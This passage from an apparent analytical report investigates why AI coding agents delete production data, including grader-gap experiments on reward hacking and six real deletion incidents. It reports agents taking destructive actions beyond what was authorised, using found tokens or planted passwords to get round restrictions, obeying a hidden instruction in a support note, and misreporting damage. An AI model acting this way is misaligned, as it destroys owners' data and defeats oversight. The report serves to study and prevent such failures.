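2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers feature *f* and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses *f*.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

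grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers it

If the first copy uses *f* 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

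They found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

The researchers tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to reward-hack. On the coding-style test, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had picked up hacking less strongly. Since even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a gap, a gap above zero doesn't prove that a model was trained on exploitable tasks.

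An auditor could adapt the method to the web shop by defining *f* as "drops the database". One copy of the agent would learn that graders reward a fast rebuild while owners want their data kept. The other would learn that graders check for the old data while owners prefer a fresh start. The rates below are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

| What the agent has learned | Drops when graders favour rebuilding | Drops when owners favour it | Grader gap |
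|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| To pass the check | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| To do what the owner wants | 15% | 75% | −60 points |

The method would distinguish all three cases, including the one in which an agent drops databases because it thinks owners don't mind. It requires access to the model's weights and a fair amount of extra training, so it suits developers better than outside auditors. The extra training might also change how readily the agent drops databases in general, but any such change should be about the same in both copies.

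### The likelier hypothesis and the missing cause

On balance, these results suggest that agents take shortcuts to pass checks rather than out of fixed habit. The shortcuts vary with the obstacle, explicit instructions reduce them sharply, and Hacker-Opus behaved well where it saw no grader. The o3 results show that the model became more sensitive to graders during reinforcement learning. But the habit hypothesis has hardly been tested fairly, since nobody has reported giving a trained agent a broken database with no task to complete and no tests to pass. Running `git reset --hard` could be a habit, because it often discards nothing in training.

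None of the results isolates outcome-only grading as the cause of destructive commands. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra differ in their training data, safety training and persistence as well as in how OpenAI scored their attempts. Anthropic deliberately changed the training in its two experiments, but it rewarded cheating in general, and neither experiment included a matched model whose grader also checked what the agent had destroyed. The o3 checkpoints come from a single run, so they show a change over training but not which part of the reward caused it. None of these sources reports how often the models already dropped databases before reinforcement learning began.

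## Working out what caused a real deletion

An auditor investigating a real loss has a single event to explain, often with only part of the log, whereas a laboratory can run a model thousands of times to measure how often it destroys things. The way the model was scored in training may not have contributed to the loss, so the auditor also has to check simpler explanations.

### Five explanations and their traces

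- **A shortcut learned in training.** Something blocked the agent, and it destroyed that thing to get past it. The log should show an obstacle, then a deletion that removes it, with no attempt in between to find out what the data was worth. Put back in the same situation, the model should delete more often after reinforcement learning than before it.
- **A habit copied from developers' writing.** Tutorials and setup guides recommend resets, and models learn from such text before reinforcement learning begins. The command should match a published recipe or a message the agent had just read, and an earlier version of the model should issue it about as often.
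- **A wrong belief about the environment.** The agent thought it was working on staging (a practice copy of a live system) or on something temporary. Its reasoning or earlier commands should name the wrong place, and the same deletion would have been harmless there.
- **A slip in a command.** The agent meant to delete one thing and wrote a command that deleted another, because of a wrong path, an unset variable or a link. The stated target and the deleted files should differ. If the agent repeats the step, it should usually get the command right.
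- **Permissions that were too broad.** The agent's account or token let it delete things the task didn't involve. The evidence is in the access settings.

One deletion can fit several of these explanations. Prisma, whose software manages the structure of databases, describes a request to add one field that ended with 87 dropped tables. When a data-loss warning stops Prisma's tool and nobody is there to answer it, the error text includes the option that ignores the warning. An agent that follows the error text will drop the tables, whatever its training rewarded. Prisma also blames agents for trying to get a command to finish without errors, which sounds more like a learned shortcut. And the project's settings file pointed to the production database, so the command ran in the wrong environment.

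For each explanation, the auditor can ask whether the data would have survived if that one thing had been different. For permissions, the answer is nearly always yes, because an agent without permission to delete the data couldn't have deleted it. Finding that permissions were too broad therefore doesn't rule out the other four explanations.

### Deleting to get past an obstacle

Two of the six cases below resemble the web shop, where an agent destroys something instead of repairing it.

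PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch while working in staging. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production database and its backups.

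*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, agrees on the main points. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, though Crane had created it only to manage web domains. Users of Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a request sent directly to its API took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions. It also recovered the data, so Crane's earlier statement that three months of bookings were gone is out of date. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the recovery came two days after the loss.

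Permissions clearly contributed. A slip is unlikely, since the request deleted the volume it named. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whatever led to the command, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* treats this one as a clear account of what went wrong. The events fit a learned shortcut and a copied habit equally well.

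The other case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let it change a system that customers use. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in The Standard in February 2026 that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the account came from four unnamed people and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

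Amazon rejects the story's conclusion and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region. Amazon calls the report of a second outage false. It now requires peer review for production access.

Both sides therefore agree that the permissions were too broad. Amazon's reply explains how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it would choose to. The reported wording is the closest match to destroy-and-rebuild in any of the six cases, but it is only a few words from unnamed sources, and nobody has published the agent's log.

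### Clean-ups aimed at the wrong thing

In the next two cases, the user had asked the agent to delete something.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code wiped DataTalks.Club's course platform in February 2026. He was adding a second website to the platform's cloud setup, against the agent's advice to keep the two separate. He managed the setup with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating duplicates.

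Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the whole production platform. It then switched to `terraform destroy`, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources through Amazon's command-line tool. The command removed the production database, the network and the automated snapshots. AWS restored the data 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see.

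Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. With the right state file, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. Deletion protection, which Grigorev has since turned on, would also have made the deletion harder. He blames himself for letting the agent run such commands without review.

We can't tell from the words "cleaner and simpler" whether the agent picked up a preference for wiping things in training. Grigorev found the reasoning logical at the time, and removing resources with the tool that created them is ordinary practice.

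The virtual-machine case comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines, identified by name. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

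According to OpenAI's summary, the model substituted these machines after failing to find the right ones, so this doesn't look like a slip. It may have misidentified them as the machines the user meant, or it may have been trying to finish the job on any three. OpenAI's general explanation, overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, is consistent with both. The model's written reasoning might show which is right, but OpenAI published only a summary.

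### Commands that deleted more than the agent intended

In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records the best-known case, in which the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up. A sub-agent (a second copy of the model working on part of the task) reportedly filled in the `$HOME` variable incorrectly and ran `rm -rf` on that directory.

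Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, called this kind of deletion an "honest mistake" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He wrote that it most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to make `$HOME` point to a temporary directory, but deleted the real home directory instead. He didn't give the exact commands, but a script might set `$HOME` to a temporary folder, do its work and then delete `$HOME` to tidy up. If the new setting applied only to an earlier command, `$HOME` would point to the user's own directory again by the time the script deleted it.

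This explanation doesn't cover every report. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a model that finished its task and then began a clean-up nobody had asked for, using the wrong path. In another case, a model ran destructive tests against a live production database, which looks more like the result of a wrong belief about the environment. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI promised a full post-mortem and began steering users towards safer permission settings.

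Anthropic's models have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the same outlet blames a collision between variables. So the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's training, though both companies train their models with reinforcement learning.

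The largest loss by number of files came in September 2026. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, folders that are really links to other folders. According to Developpez's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written its own clean-up script, which didn't recognise the links. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the deletion followed the links into the live project. The deletion also damaged the Git repository beyond recovery, and there was no remote backup. All of this rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

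The home directories and linked files weren't blocking the agent's task, so a learned shortcut doesn't explain these losses. Training may still have contributed by not correcting carelessness, since deleting a home directory in a throwaway container often doesn't lower the score.

### The six cases compared

"Excluded" means that the published account, taken at face value, contradicts the explanation.

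| Case | Learned shortcut | Copied habit | Wrong environment | Slip | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Open | Open | Supported, weakly | Excluded | Supported |
| Kiro | Open | Open | Open | Excluded | Supported |
| DataTalks.Club | Open | Open | Supported | Excluded | Supported |
| Virtual machines | Open | Open | Open | Excluded | Supported |
| Home directories | Excluded | Open | Open | Supported | Supported |
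| Windows junctions | Excluded | Open | Excluded | Supported | Supported |

The public record contains no positive evidence of a learned shortcut in any of the six cases, partly because that evidence would come from comparing the model with an earlier version, which only the developer can do. All six cases involved broad permissions, but they were also all losses that made the news, so they exclude attempted deletions that permissions blocked. Six cases selected this way can't show how much either cause matters in general.

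### Measuring what permissions and databases contribute

The strongest evidence that permissions and database design determine the harm comes from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (November 2026), by the developers of the database tool LibreDB Studio. They registered their hypotheses before the experiment and disclosed that they also sell a commercial product.

In the half of the study that involves no AI, a script made 22 standard mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, in four relational databases. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that apply to PostgreSQL permanently destroyed marked rows, as did 18 of 21 in MySQL. With the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation, permanent losses fell to zero in all four databases. This mainly confirms that the vendors' instructions work, because no new data arrived between the backup and the mistake.

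Restricting permissions helped less. A least-privilege account, which can read and change rows but can't drop tables, prevented every dropped table but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates, since applications need to delete and update rows. It also didn't stop the script from running a staging clean-up against production, because the account had the same rights in both places. A restricted account may therefore not help when an agent is wrong about which environment it is in.

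In the other half, small open-weight models carried out tasks in nine database systems, over 9,468 trials. The prompts contained hazards, such as a disk that was 95% full or somebody wanting staging cleared, but no warnings. Agents used either the default account, which had full rights in most systems, or the least-privilege one. Nobody had prepared a backup.

The table gives results for the four main models, and each figure is based on about 432 trials. It leaves out SQLite, which has no user accounts to restrict. "Original rows" excludes trials in which agents destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table.

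| Database | Any marked rows lost, default account | Original rows lost, default account | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

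Cassandra is the best example of design preventing harm. With the default account, agents destroyed marked rows in Cassandra in 14.4% of trials. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, so the researchers could undo every loss.

In Valkey, the layout turned a small mistake into a serious one because production data was in the database where every connection starts. In 23 trials, an agent working on staging didn't switch databases before running the command that empties the current one, so it wiped production. The least-privilege account blocked that command, and no original rows were lost.

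In PostgreSQL and MySQL, least privilege mostly protected the spare copy. Much of the remaining loss occurred when agents followed a hidden instruction in a support note to delete cancelled orders, which the account's permissions allowed. In the disk-space task, some agents that couldn't empty or drop a table deleted rows from it instead. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials in PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 in MySQL.

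In one task, similar to the web shop, five orders with negative totals break a nightly report, and the prompt asks the agent to get the report working again. In 19 of 612 trials, agents deleted production orders without touching any marked rows, so the study's main measure did not count these losses.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With the default account, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models and from 0% to 15.5% across the nine databases. The study supports the claim that backups and automatic snapshots can prevent nearly all permanent loss, and that restricted accounts help when they block the operation that does the damage. It doesn't show that permissions alone determine whether data is lost.

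The study is limited as a guide to the six cases because it tested no frontier models or commercial agents and covered only commands sent to a database. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club instead lost their data through cloud tools that delete a whole database from outside.

### Permissions set the damage, inclination sets the frequency

Someone who thinks training incentives matter can accept all of these results. The expected number of losses is

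losses = sessions × *a* × *p*

where *a* is the share of sessions in which the agent tries an unwanted deletion, and *p* is the chance that the deletion goes through and nobody can undo it. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a year, with *a* = 0.1% and *p* = 5%. It should expect 100 attempts and five losses. Halving either number halves the losses. If the company then adopts a model that tries unwanted deletions three times as often, its losses triple, although its permissions haven't changed.

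Permissions and backups largely determine *p* and how much damage each loss does. The model's inclination determines much of *a*, and the break-even calculation for the web shop suggests that training can change that inclination.

The two numbers also affect each other, because an agent trying to get past an obstacle may try to get around its permissions too. In the database study, a table contained a planted administrator's password. Restricted agents came across it in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had refused a command. One model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password, and another in 4 of 34, so the permissions an owner sets offer less protection against some models than against others. In a separate task, agents that were denied permission to delete a log guessed at other accounts in 127 of 288 trials, without success. The PocketOS agent likewise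 found a token with more power than its task needed.

Permissions are still just as urgent, because owners can restrict a token or set up a backup today, while only developers can retrain the model. Even a model with no tendency to destroy things will sometimes write a wrong path.

### Records that would settle a case

The session log should contain every command and its output, along with any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion. The agent's later explanations are a poor substitute. In the database study, at least 20% of trials with damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. Agents missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports they wrote.

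The auditor also needs the settings as they were at the time of the deletion, including the token's scope, the sandbox mode, the environment variables and, for Terraform, the state file. These are easy to lose because owners tend to correct them within hours.

With the log and settings, the developer can restart the model from the step before the deletion and run it repeatedly in a copy of the system, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their own staff's sessions. The developer can then test each explanation by changing one thing at a time.

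| Replay | Result to look for | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, nothing changed | Most runs name the right target and delete only that | Slip |
| The agent learns that the target is in production | Deletions nearly stop | Wrong environment |
| The token covers only what the task needs | The agent still tries, but the data survives | Broad permissions |
| Checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | It deletes about as often | Copied habit |
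| Checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | It deletes much less often | Learned shortcut |

Suppose that, in a replay of PocketOS, the released model deletes the volume in 60 of 100 runs, and a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning deletes it in 20 of 100. Chance wouldn't explain the difference, which is about six standard errors. Reinforcement learning would have made the deletion three times as likely, but the earlier checkpoint's 20 deletions would suggest that the model already had part of the habit. If telling the released model that the volume serves production reduced its deletions from 60 to 5, a wrong belief about the volume would have contributed too.

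The earlier checkpoint may delete less only because it is bad at using tools. The auditor can reduce this problem by giving both models the same session up to the deletion and comparing only their next commands. Even then, a higher deletion rate after training wouldn't show that outcome-only grading was responsible. To test that, the developer would also need a matched model trained with a grader that checks what survived.

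Usually no single party holds all of these records. The user has the session log, the cloud provider has the request records, and the developer has the checkpoints. The published accounts of the six cases include neither a replay nor a comparison with an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI could do both on its own for the virtual-machine case, since it owns the model, the session and the machines' logs.
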